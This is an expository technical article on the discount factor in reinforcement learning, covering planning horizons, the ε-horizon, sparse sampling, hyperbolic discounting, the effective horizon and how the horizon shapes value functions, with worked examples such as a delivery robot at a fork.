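# Discount factor, planning horizon and policy complexity in reinforcement learning

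## Markov decision processes, value functions and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Almost all of the field's theory weights rewards by their delay. The discount factor, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.9, and about a thousandth as much at γ = 0.5. A designer can therefore give the far future less weight in an agent's choices by lowering γ. Anyone who has to check what the agent has learned may want to know whether this makes its behaviour simpler and easier for a person to read, and what is lost in exchange.

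### The definitions, on one small example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and expected rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state.

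A delivery robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it finds a parcel worth a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it goes right, it gets no reward on that step and reaches a sticky door. Each push opens the door with probability one half. If the door opens, the robot gets a parcel worth 3 and the task ends; if not, it pushes again on the next step. The example has three states (fork, door, end), and only the fork offers a choice, so there are two policies: go left, or go right and keep pushing.

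The discounted return is the sum of all future rewards, each with its weight:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The reward for the current action has weight 1, the next has weight γ, the one after that γ², and so on. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows π. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows π afterwards.

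Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find these values, because the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, V^\pi(s')$$

At the door, a push earns 3 with probability one half, so 1.5 on average, and with probability one half the robot is still at the door one step later. Hence $V(\text{door}) = 1.5 + 0.5\gamma V(\text{door})$, which gives $V(\text{door}) = 3/(2-\gamma)$. Going right at the fork earns nothing immediately and puts the robot at the door one step later, so $Q(\text{fork}, \text{right}) = \gamma V(\text{door}) = 3\gamma/(2-\gamma)$. For going left, $Q(\text{fork}, \text{left}) = 1$ at every discount factor.

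An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest optimal Q. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and the second-best action. For the robot at the fork:

| γ | V(door) | Q(fork, right) | Q(fork, left) | Better action | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 | left | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 1 | left | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 | tie | 0 |
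| 0.9 | 2.73 | 2.45 | 1 | right | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 2.94 | 1 | right | 1.94 |

The values change smoothly with γ, but the policy stays the same over a range of discount factors and then switches at γ = 0.5. Near that point the gap between the Q-values is small, so a small error in the robot's estimate of the door's odds can make it choose the wrong action. The robot still chooses correctly if the error in each Q-value is less than half the gap.

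*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses forks of this kind to motivate its method. In one, the better branch also changes at γ = 0.5, and in another, the left branch is better at very low and very high discount factors while the right branch is better in between. This second pattern occurs, for example, if left gives a reward of 3 immediately and 8 two steps later, while right gives 10 one step later. Left is then worth $3 + 8\gamma^2$ and right $10\gamma$, so left is better below 0.5, right is better between 0.5 and 0.75, and left is better above 0.75. An agent with a very short horizon can therefore choose the same action as one with a very long horizon, but for different reasons.

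### Why discount at all

One reason to discount is to keep returns finite. If one machine earns 1 on every step forever and another earns 2, both undiscounted totals are infinite, so we can't use them to rank the machines. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 20. In general, if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no return exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Tasks that are sure to end don't need discounting to keep returns finite. The robot's door, for example, is worth exactly 3 at γ = 1. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the field's usual practice as setting γ below 1 for tasks that go on indefinitely and γ = 1 for tasks that come in episodes.

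Discounting also makes the standard algorithms converge. Value iteration, the simplest form of dynamic programming, starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each one with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the best available action. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. For any given action, the reward terms cancel and the averages over next states differ by at most $d$, so the updated values differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the best action cannot increase this bound. Each sweep is therefore a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, and repeated sweeps converge to a single solution.

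For the robot's door at γ = 0.9, a starting guess of 0 rises to 1.5, 2.18 and 2.48 over the first three sweeps and converges to 2.73. Each sweep multiplies the error by 0.45, which is better than the guaranteed 0.9 because half of all pushes end the task. The guarantee weakens as γ nears 1. Cutting an initial error to a hundredth takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99. Needing fewer sweeps is the oldest practical reason for planning with a lower discount factor than the task calls for.

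A different kind of reason to discount is that people may prefer to receive rewards sooner. Economists have long modelled preferences over time in this way, and Pitis credits Koopmans (1960) with the first derivation of discounted additive utility from axioms. However, a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), which Pitis cites, concluded that the model "has little empirical support" as a description of people. Pitis adds that this doesn't settle how a rational agent should discount, since people often break rules of rationality. His own objection is that a fixed γ can't express some preferences that seem reasonable. He imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low, middle and high path has a utility of 100, 0 and 50 respectively, and the agent may jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns plausible utilities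 to several routes with jumps. No Markov decision process with those three states and a fixed discount factor below 1 reproduces all of these utilities. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes give two of the paths without jumps utilities of −30 and −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the two paths in reverse order.

Pitis then derives a more general form from seven axioms, in which the discount factor may vary with state and action and may even exceed 1 temporarily, as long as there is discounting in the long run. He also shows that there is always a process with a fixed γ below 1 that matches the utility of the *optimal* policy, though it can give the wrong utility for worse policies.

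The last reason for discounting applies even if the agent has no preference for earlier rewards. Suppose the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, whatever the agent does. The task is still running after $k$ steps with probability $\gamma^k$, so this is also the probability that the agent receives a reward $k$ steps away. The expected *undiscounted* total in this interrupted task therefore equals the expected discounted return in the uninterrupted one.

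The idea goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. A stochastic game has two players whose joint moves determine the payoff and the odds of the next state; a Markov decision process is the one-player case. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* describes Shapley's version, every step carries some non-zero chance of ending the game, so play stops with probability 1 and expected payoffs are finite. Lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, set out the proof. Let $s$ be the smallest chance of stopping at any step and $M$ the largest payoff in absolute value. The expected total is then at most

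$$M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \dots = \frac{M}{s}$$

and the update that computes the game's value is a contraction with factor $1-s$. Put $s = 1-\gamma$, and these are the bound and the convergence result given above for discounting. Gimbert and Zielonka, in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*, carry the equivalence further, to a wider family of games that has both a stopping form and a discounted form.

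A constant γ assumes the same chance of stopping everywhere, whereas in Shapley's games that chance may differ between states and moves. If an agent's actions affect how long the task lasts, the transition function has to represent that effect because a constant discount factor can't. Random stopping and discounting are also equivalent only in their expected totals. A return cut short by random stopping varies more from run to run than a discounted sum does.

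### The discount that defines the task and the discount that finds the policy

These reasons for discounting concern two different discount factors. If tasks can actually break off, or the people who set the task actually prefer early rewards, discounting is part of the problem. If the designer only wants the algorithm to converge faster, the discount factor is a setting of the algorithm. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the two. The evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, is part of the problem's definition, along with the states, actions, transitions and rewards, and it is used to measure how good any policy is. The algorithm uses the planning discount factor, which the paper calls the guidance discount factor, to search for a policy, and this may be lower. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in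 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly distinguishes an evaluation environment, which has the true transitions and the true $\gamma$, from a planning environment, which has a learned model and a discount factor no higher than the true $\gamma$.

If the robot has an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.4, it plans as though the task had a 60 per cent chance of ending after each step, when the real chance is 1 per cent. It goes left and collects 1, although going right is worth 2.94 under the evaluation discount, so its planning loss is 1.94. Had the designer lowered the evaluation discount to 0.4 as well, the task itself would have changed, going left would be correct, and the robot would lose nothing. The loss in the opening question arises only when someone lowers the planning discount and leaves the evaluation discount alone, which is the case of most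 interest here.

Many experiments use one symbol for both the discount used in planning and the discount used in scoring, so readers have to check how the agent is scored to see which one varies. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also counts the value of gathering information, in tasks where the agent cannot see the full state. The paper runs both at discount factors of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 and compares their success rates. That measure doesn't involve γ, so the paper in effect varies the planning discount. In two tasks that call for several observations, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 made both agents short-sighted and erased the information-seeking agent's advantage. At 0.99, that agent led by 7 percentage points in one task and by 22 in the other. In a third task, with a single observation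 action, both agents succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at every setting. These are three small test problems, but they show that the effect of a planning discount depends on how many steps the task needs.

### The argument in four links

The case for expecting a more readable agent from a lower planning discount runs through four steps.

1. Discount to horizon. A lower γ means that rewards beyond some number of steps have almost no weight. The cut-off depends on how much remaining weight one is willing to ignore (the ε-horizon makes this exact); planning algorithms that search a tree of possible futures often use $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.
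2. Horizon to value function. If distant rewards have almost no weight, the value of a state depends mainly on events near it.
3. Value function to policy. If only nearby events matter, fewer policies can turn out to be optimal, and the optimal ones take less to write down.
4. Policy to human understanding. A policy that takes less to write down is easier for a person to inspect and predict.

The first two links are mathematical, and the main open question about them is how strong the effect is. The third contains two claims that are easy to confuse, one about how many policies can be optimal and one about how long a description each policy needs. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of the claim about number, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. Their theorem counts the policies that can be optimal but doesn't measure the length of their descriptions. For example, the robot's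 policy at the fork changes from "left" at γ = 0.4 to "right" at γ = 0.9 without needing a longer description.

The fourth link is about people, so no theorem about Markov decision processes can establish it, but the robot example gives the argument some support. The robot's two policies are equally short, yet the second takes more to explain. To explain why the robot goes left at γ = 0, an inspector needs to know only that left earns an immediate reward of 1 and right earns none. To explain why it goes right at γ = 0.9, the inspector needs to know the prize behind the door, the odds that a push will open it, and the discount factor.

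## How a discount factor sets a planning horizon

Discounted weights never reach zero, so the horizon depends on how much of the remaining future we choose to ignore. This tolerance can be a share of the total weight or an absolute amount of reward, and the two can give very different horizons for the same γ.

### Two formulas for the ε-horizon

The weights of all steps from now on add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Without the first $H$ steps, they add up to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. The share of the total weight that lies beyond the first $H$ steps is therefore $\gamma^H$. The ε-horizon by share of weight is the smallest $H$ that brings this share down to ε or less:

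$$H_{\text{share}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the horizon this way for any discount function with a finite total weight and gives this formula for a constant γ.

A share of weight is not yet an amount of reward. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the rewards after the first $H$ steps can add or subtract at most

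$$\frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, state this as the largest possible difference between a value function that counts $H$ steps and one that counts them all. Requiring it to be at most ε and solving for $H$ gives the ε-horizon by absolute value:

$$H_{\text{abs}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(R_{\max}/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

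This is usually the longer of the two, because the total return can be large. At γ = 0.99 and $R_{\max} = 1$, the return can reach 100, so an error of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the maximum. The absolute version also depends on the unit of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but adds about 229 steps to the horizon at γ = 0.99.

The table compares both with the mean horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, for ε = 0.01 and $R_{\max} = 1$:

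| γ | Mean horizon | Weight beyond the mean horizon | ε-horizon by share | ε-horizon by absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 | 11,508 |

The 44 and 459 steps match the numbers of value-iteration sweeps given earlier, because each sweep looks one step further ahead.

The horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99 can thus be 100, 459 or 917 steps, depending on the definition. The mean horizon, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the usual choice in tree search, leaves out more than a third of the weight at this discount factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the absolute formula and, for γ near 1, the approximation $\ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. The approximation omits the term $\ln(1/(1-\gamma))$ and gives about 460 steps instead of 917.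 For γ near 1, the ε-horizon by share is also close to a fixed multiple of the mean horizon, about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The definitions therefore rank discount factors in the same order, but comparing step counts across papers requires knowing which definition each paper uses and, for an ε-horizon, the value of ε.

### Steps and seconds

All of these horizons are measured in decisions. A robot that decides once a second with γ = 0.99 has a mean horizon of 100 seconds. If it decides ten times a second with the same γ, its mean horizon drops to 10 seconds, and its ε-horizon by share drops from 459 seconds to 46.

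Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, write the discount factor as $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, where λ is the hazard rate, the constant rate at which the task might end. This form makes it easy to correct for step length. If λ is a rate per second and each step lasts Δ seconds, then $\gamma = e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, so cutting the step to a tenth means replacing γ with its tenth root, here about 0.999. Two agents with the same γ but different step lengths plan over different stretches of time, so an inspector needs both γ and the step length to know how far ahead an agent looks.

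### When the horizon settles a decision

Suppose a planner considers only the next $H$ rewards. Let $Q_H(s,a)$ be the most it can expect to collect in those $H$ steps, with discounting, if it starts with action $a$. Let $B = \gamma^H R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ be the tail bound, and suppose no reward is negative. The true optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ can't be lower than $Q_H(s,a)$, since an agent can follow the best $H$-step plan and whatever comes later does no harm. It can't be higher than $Q_H(s,a) + B$ either, since no policy collects more than $Q_H(s,a)$ in the first $H$ steps or more than $B$ afterwards. Hence

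$$Q_H(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a) \le Q_H(s,a) + B$$

If the action gap at $s$ exceeds $B$, a planner that ignores rewards beyond $H$ steps still picks the best action. If rewards can be negative, ignoring those later rewards can make an action's value look too high or too low, so the gap has to exceed $2B$.

The same inequality gives a test that doesn't require knowing the true gap. If one action's $H$-step value exceeds every other action's by more than $B$, that action is optimal, and an inspector checking the choice can ignore everything beyond step $H$.

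The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a much shorter horizon is often enough. For the delivery robot at γ = 0.9, the gap at the fork is 1.45 and no step has an expected reward above 1.5, so the tail bound first falls below the gap at $H = 23$. But with a two-step lookahead, going right is worth 1.35 and going left is worth 1, so the robot already chooses correctly. The bound is loose because it allows for a reward of up to 1.5 on every later step forever, whereas the robot's task usually ends after a few pushes.

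When the only reward is far away, pursuing it can be optimal even at a small discount factor. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to a reward of 1 after a delay of 50 steps, the right branch is a dead end, and there are no other rewards. At γ = 0.5, the first seven steps carry more than 99 per cent of the discount weight, and going left is worth only $0.5^{50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. Left is still optimal because going right is worth 0. The same is true at every discount factor above 0, so the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which optimal policies stop changing, is 0 for this task.

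A planner that stops after seven steps finds a value of 0 on both sides and has no basis for choosing between them. This is consistent with the condition above, which requires 52 steps when the gap is that small. The ε-horizon limits how much a distant reward can add to a value, but whether that amount decides the action depends on the other rewards available. A reward of one billionth one step down the right-hand branch would reverse the choice, as would a tiny error in the estimated values. Such errors are a difficulty for learning systems that combine low discount factors with sparse rewards. A low discount factor alone therefore doesn't justify an inspector in ignoring distant events, because they can still determine the policy wherever nearby rewards are absent or equal.

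### Sparse sampling: a planner built on the horizon

The classic use of the ε-horizon is in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002). Value iteration updates every state, which is impractical when there are billions of them. Sparse sampling chooses an action only for the agent's current state, and it needs only a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action.

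*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the recursion. From the current state, the planner tries each action $C$ times in the simulator and records the next states. It does the same from each of those states and continues to depth $H$, where it usually sets all values to 0. It then works backwards. For each action it adds the immediate reward to γ times the average value of the $C$ sampled successors:

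$$\hat Q_d(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \max_{a'} \hat Q_{d-1}(s'_i,a')$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps left to look ahead. At the root, the planner takes the action with the highest estimate. Error comes from averaging over $C$ samples and from ignoring everything below depth $H$. Setting $H$ to the ε-horizon by absolute value keeps the second error below ε. Kearns and colleagues prove that a sampled tree covering only a vanishing fraction of the full tree is enough to find a near-optimal action from any state.

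The number of simulator calls doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives it as $O((|A|/\varepsilon)^H)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Even with two actions and only ten samples each, fewer than the guarantee would require, every state in the tree has 20 successors. With a planning discount of γ = 0.5, the absolute horizon is 8 and the lowest level of the tree has about 26 billion states. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 66 and the lowest level has about $10^{86}$ states, which is impossible to compute.

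If the states are few enough to list, long horizons require far fewer samples. According to the same survey, which cites Azar and colleagues (2013), the number of samples needed then grows in proportion to $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by a thousand, a steep but polynomial increase.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) notes that planning with only a black-box simulator requires, in the worst case, computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. The paper's own planner draws one shared set of next states per level and evaluates all candidate actions against that set, weighting each sampled state by how likely the action was to lead there. This replaces the branching tree with a stack of layers. The paper proves error bounds that depend only polynomially on the horizon if the sampled states overlap enough with those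 the actions would reach, values vary smoothly and the sampled actions include good ones. The planner matched or beat tree-based planners in the tested settings of three continuous-control benchmarks. The computational case for a short horizon is therefore strongest for tree search on problems that don't meet these conditions.

### Fixed and hyperbolic discounting

Instead of a constant γ, an agent can use a fixed horizon, which counts the next $h$ rewards, usually at full weight, and ignores all later ones. In the lone-reward example, a fixed horizon of 50 steps excludes the distant reward, whereas γ = 0.5 gives it a small weight that still decides the policy. Only a hard cut-off guarantees that nothing beyond a given step affects the agent's choice.

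De Asis and colleagues built a learning method on such cut-offs, in which the agent learns a separate value function for each horizon from 1 to $H$. The function for horizon $h$ adds the immediate reward to the next state's value at horizon $h-1$, and the value at horizon 0 is 0. Because no function is updated from its own estimates, the method avoids an instability that can make ordinary value learning diverge when it combines approximation with data from another policy. The method needs $H$ value updates on every step, though the agent can make them in parallel. The difference between the values for two consecutive horizons under the same policy is the expected reward at one specific future step, which a single discounted value doesn't give.

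A cut-off that moves with the agent can make its preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose the agent counts only the next ten rewards, and must eventually choose between a reward of 1, which is now the tenth, and a reward of 2, which is the eleventh. It now prefers the 1, because it doesn't count the 2. One step later it counts both and prefers the 2. With a constant γ this can't happen, since waiting a step multiplies both values by the same factor. According to Fedus and colleagues, Strotz (1955) showed that discounting by a constant γ (exponential discounting) is the only consistent scheme in which weights depend on the delay from the present.

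Leike avoids the inconsistency differently, by making a reward's weight depend on the time step at which it arrives instead of on the delay before it arrives. The horizon can then change as the agent ages. With equal weights up to a deadline at step 100, the ε-horizon for ε = 0.01 is 99 steps at the start and 10 steps when ten steps remain. With weights of $1/t^2$, the horizon at step $t$ is about $99t$ steps, so it grows as the agent ages.

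Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward with delay $t$ a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way, although researchers have debated how accurate the model is. Their example is a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million, yet many would wait the extra day if the choice were between 365 and 366 days from now. The hyperbolic formula reproduces both choices at $k = 0.2$ per day. A constant γ cannot reproduce both, because it favors waiting only if $1.1\gamma$ exceeds 1, regardless of the date.

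Such a reversal need not be irrational. As Fedus and colleagues explain, Sozou (1998) derived hyperbolic weights from uncertainty about risk. A known hazard rate λ gives a constant γ, as above. If the agent doesn't know λ and assigns it an exponential distribution with mean $k$, its average chance of surviving $t$ steps is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

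An agent that has survived for a long time has reason to think the hazard is low, and so discounts further delay less.

The integral is a weighted average of exponential discounts. Fedus and colleagues used this to build an agent that learned action values for many discount factors at once and combined them into an approximately hyperbolic value. They also found that learning several horizons together as a side task often improved Rainbow, a strong agent, in Atari games, and that this improvement did not depend on hyperbolic discounting.

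Hyperbolic weights have no ε-horizon by share in a task that never ends. Their sum is infinite, and the weights left after any number of steps also have an infinite sum, so there is no point beyond which only 1 per cent of the weight remains. Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end.

### The effective horizon of a task

Some authors call the ε-horizon the "effective horizon". *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses the same name for a different quantity, a property of the task. It is how deep an agent must search to find the right next action if it acts at random after the search ends. The paper uses γ = 1 throughout, though its theory also covers lower values.

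They define the effective horizon through a simple algorithm. At each step of an episode, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions, plays out the rest of the episode $m$ times with random actions after each sequence, and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2A^km$ steps of experience, which equals $T^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It combines the depth of the search with the number of random trials needed to tell good actions from bad.

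Three of their examples show how the effective horizon depends on the rewards. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a reward of 1 immediately, the effective horizon is short and hardly depends on the episode length $T$. It is just as short if all those rewards arrive at the end of the episode, because random play still collects more of them after a correct action than after a wrong one.

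The delayed version shows how the effective horizon differs from the ε-horizon. At the start of a 50-step episode with γ = 0.5, all the reward lies far beyond the seven-step ε-horizon. But discounting shrinks the values of all actions at a given step by the same factor, so their relative differences stay the same, and so does the bound on the effective horizon that Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan derive from those differences.

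To test the idea, they built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic tasks from three standard benchmark collections, Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid. They trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each task for five million steps. Choosing the action with the highest value under random play was already optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved and 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

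Training time predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual training time and 0.74 with DQN's. Another measure, which counts how many steps of reward an agent must consider and excludes everything later, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. Predictions from the effective horizon were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, while those from the other measure were off by about 100,000. The results were weaker for reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward that carry information about later consequences. In 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, the effective horizon predicted changes in PPO's training time better than the other measure did (0.48 against 0.20) but changes in DQN's worse (0.35 against 0.70). Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of a task, and it doesn't account for generalisation, in which an agent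 applies what works in one state to similar states.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the work to stochastic tasks. They gave each of the 155 tasks a 25 per cent chance, at every step, of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95 per cent of the optimal return. They also designed an algorithm that explores at random, fits those values with a neural network and adds a few steps of lookahead. It solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve.

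*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one family of tasks, always taking the action with the highest value under random play is optimal. In these tasks, a language model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem and earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. Every word added leads to a new state that no other path reaches, so the task forms a tree. The value of an action under random play is then proportional to the probability of reaching a correct answer afterwards. It is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still reachable, so always taking the highest-valued action leads to a correct answer whenever one exists. The theorem assumes that these values are known exactly. Estimating them can still take an enormous number of trials, as in the task where only one sequence of actions is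 rewarded. The greedy choice is optimal in that task too, but the effective horizon is as long as the episode.

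## What a shorter horizon does to the value function

A short proof shows that a lower discount factor makes the value of a state depend mainly on nearby events. But values that depend on nearby events aren't always easier to learn accurately, and in several experiments low discount factors made them harder to learn.

### The locality bound

Say that two states look alike for $k$ steps if every plan available from one of them has a counterpart from the other with the same expected reward on each of the next $k$ steps. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $V_k(s)$ be the most an agent can expect to collect in $k$ steps from state $s$, with discounting. If $s$ and $s'$ look alike for $k$ steps, then $V_k(s) = V_k(s')$. As with the Q-values in the previous section, $V^*(s)$ is at least $V_k(s)$ and exceeds it by at most the tail bound, $\gamma^k R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The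 same limits hold for $s'$, so both optimal values lie in one interval, and they can't be further apart than its length:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \frac{\gamma^k R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

No tighter bound holds in general. If two corridors give no reward for $k$ steps, after which one gives $R_{\max}$ on every step forever and the other still gives nothing, their values differ by exactly the bound. If rewards can be negative, $R_{\max}$ in the bound becomes the difference between the highest and lowest reward.

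No state is worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is a fraction $\gamma^k$ of the maximum value. For states that look alike for 10 steps, that fraction is 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.5, 35 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. Knowing everything within 10 steps of a state therefore determines its value almost exactly at γ = 0.5 but hardly at all at γ = 0.99, where reaching 0.1 per cent takes 688 steps.

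Research on networked agents uses a bound of the same form. If each agent directly affects only its neighbours, a change more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach a given agent. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) proves that, under a fixed policy, such a change alters the agent's Q-values by at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is the largest reward. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) covers agents that can observe others several links away, which lets influence spread faster and makes Q-values depend more on distant agents. For example, if each agent observes its immediate neighbours, influence can travel two links per step, and at γ = 0.5 the bound shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 per link instead of 0.5.

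A low discount factor is enough to make values local, but it isn't necessary. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that influence can fade faster than γ if the system quickly forgets its starting state. According to *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026), influence can fade exponentially with distance even when agents maximise average reward without discounting.

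Locality can also reduce the memory needed to store a value function. *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks* (2025) shows this for control problems in which distant parts of a system barely affect each other. The optimal value function in these problems nearly splits into pieces that each depend on fewer variables, so a smaller neural network can represent it.

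### The space of possible value functions

Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, studied how hard an optimal value function is to represent, rather than to learn. A value function over $n$ states is a list of $n$ numbers. They considered every list that is the optimal value function of some Markov decision process with those states, a given γ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$.

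These lists fill a cube with one dimension per state and sides of length $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. No value can lie outside that range. Lehnert and colleagues show that every point inside the cube is possible by taking any list $v$ in it and building a process in which no action changes the state. In state $s$, one action gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)v_s$ per step, and all others give zero. Taking the rewarded action forever is worth exactly $v_s$.

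They then computed the cube's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the members of a set can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each state, write $\sigma_i = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails, and find the member of the set that best matches the tosses. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

$$\mathcal{R}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{x \in X} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i x_i\right]$$

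In the cube, the best match has the highest possible value wherever the coin came up heads and 0 wherever it came up tails. Half the coins come up heads on average, so the complexity is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$, this is 1 at γ = 0.5, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, regardless of the number of states. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that a longer horizon makes the solution harder to represent, while a larger state space only makes it harder to learn.

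The formula is correct, but it measures the size of the numbers. Multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, and the cube has sides of length $R_{\max}$ and complexity $R_{\max}/2$ at every discount factor. No decision changes, because all Q-values shrink by the same factor. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars would likewise multiply the complexity by 100 without making any task harder. Lehnert and colleagues themselves point out that doubling a value function raises the measure. Moreover, the tasks that fill the cube in their proof are ones where the agent never goes anywhere, so looking ahead is of no use in them. (Jiang and colleagues' count of possible policies, covered in the next section, doesn't depend on the scale of the values.)

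### An offset that grows with the horizon

Large values can still cause trouble if the differences between them stay small. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain when this happens, using a result that goes back to Blackwell (1962). Under a fixed policy π, the value function splits into three terms:

$$V^\pi(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v_\pi(s) + e_\gamma(s)$$

Here $r(\pi)$ is the long-run average reward per step. The second term, the differential value, is how much more or less than average the agent collects because it starts in $s$, and it doesn't depend on γ. The last term is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. Naik and colleagues state the result for ergodic tasks with finitely many states and actions. These tasks go on forever, and their average reward is the same wherever the agent starts.

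Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and nothing otherwise, so the average reward is 1:

| γ | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(A) − V(B) | Difference as a share of V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 2.0 | 2% |

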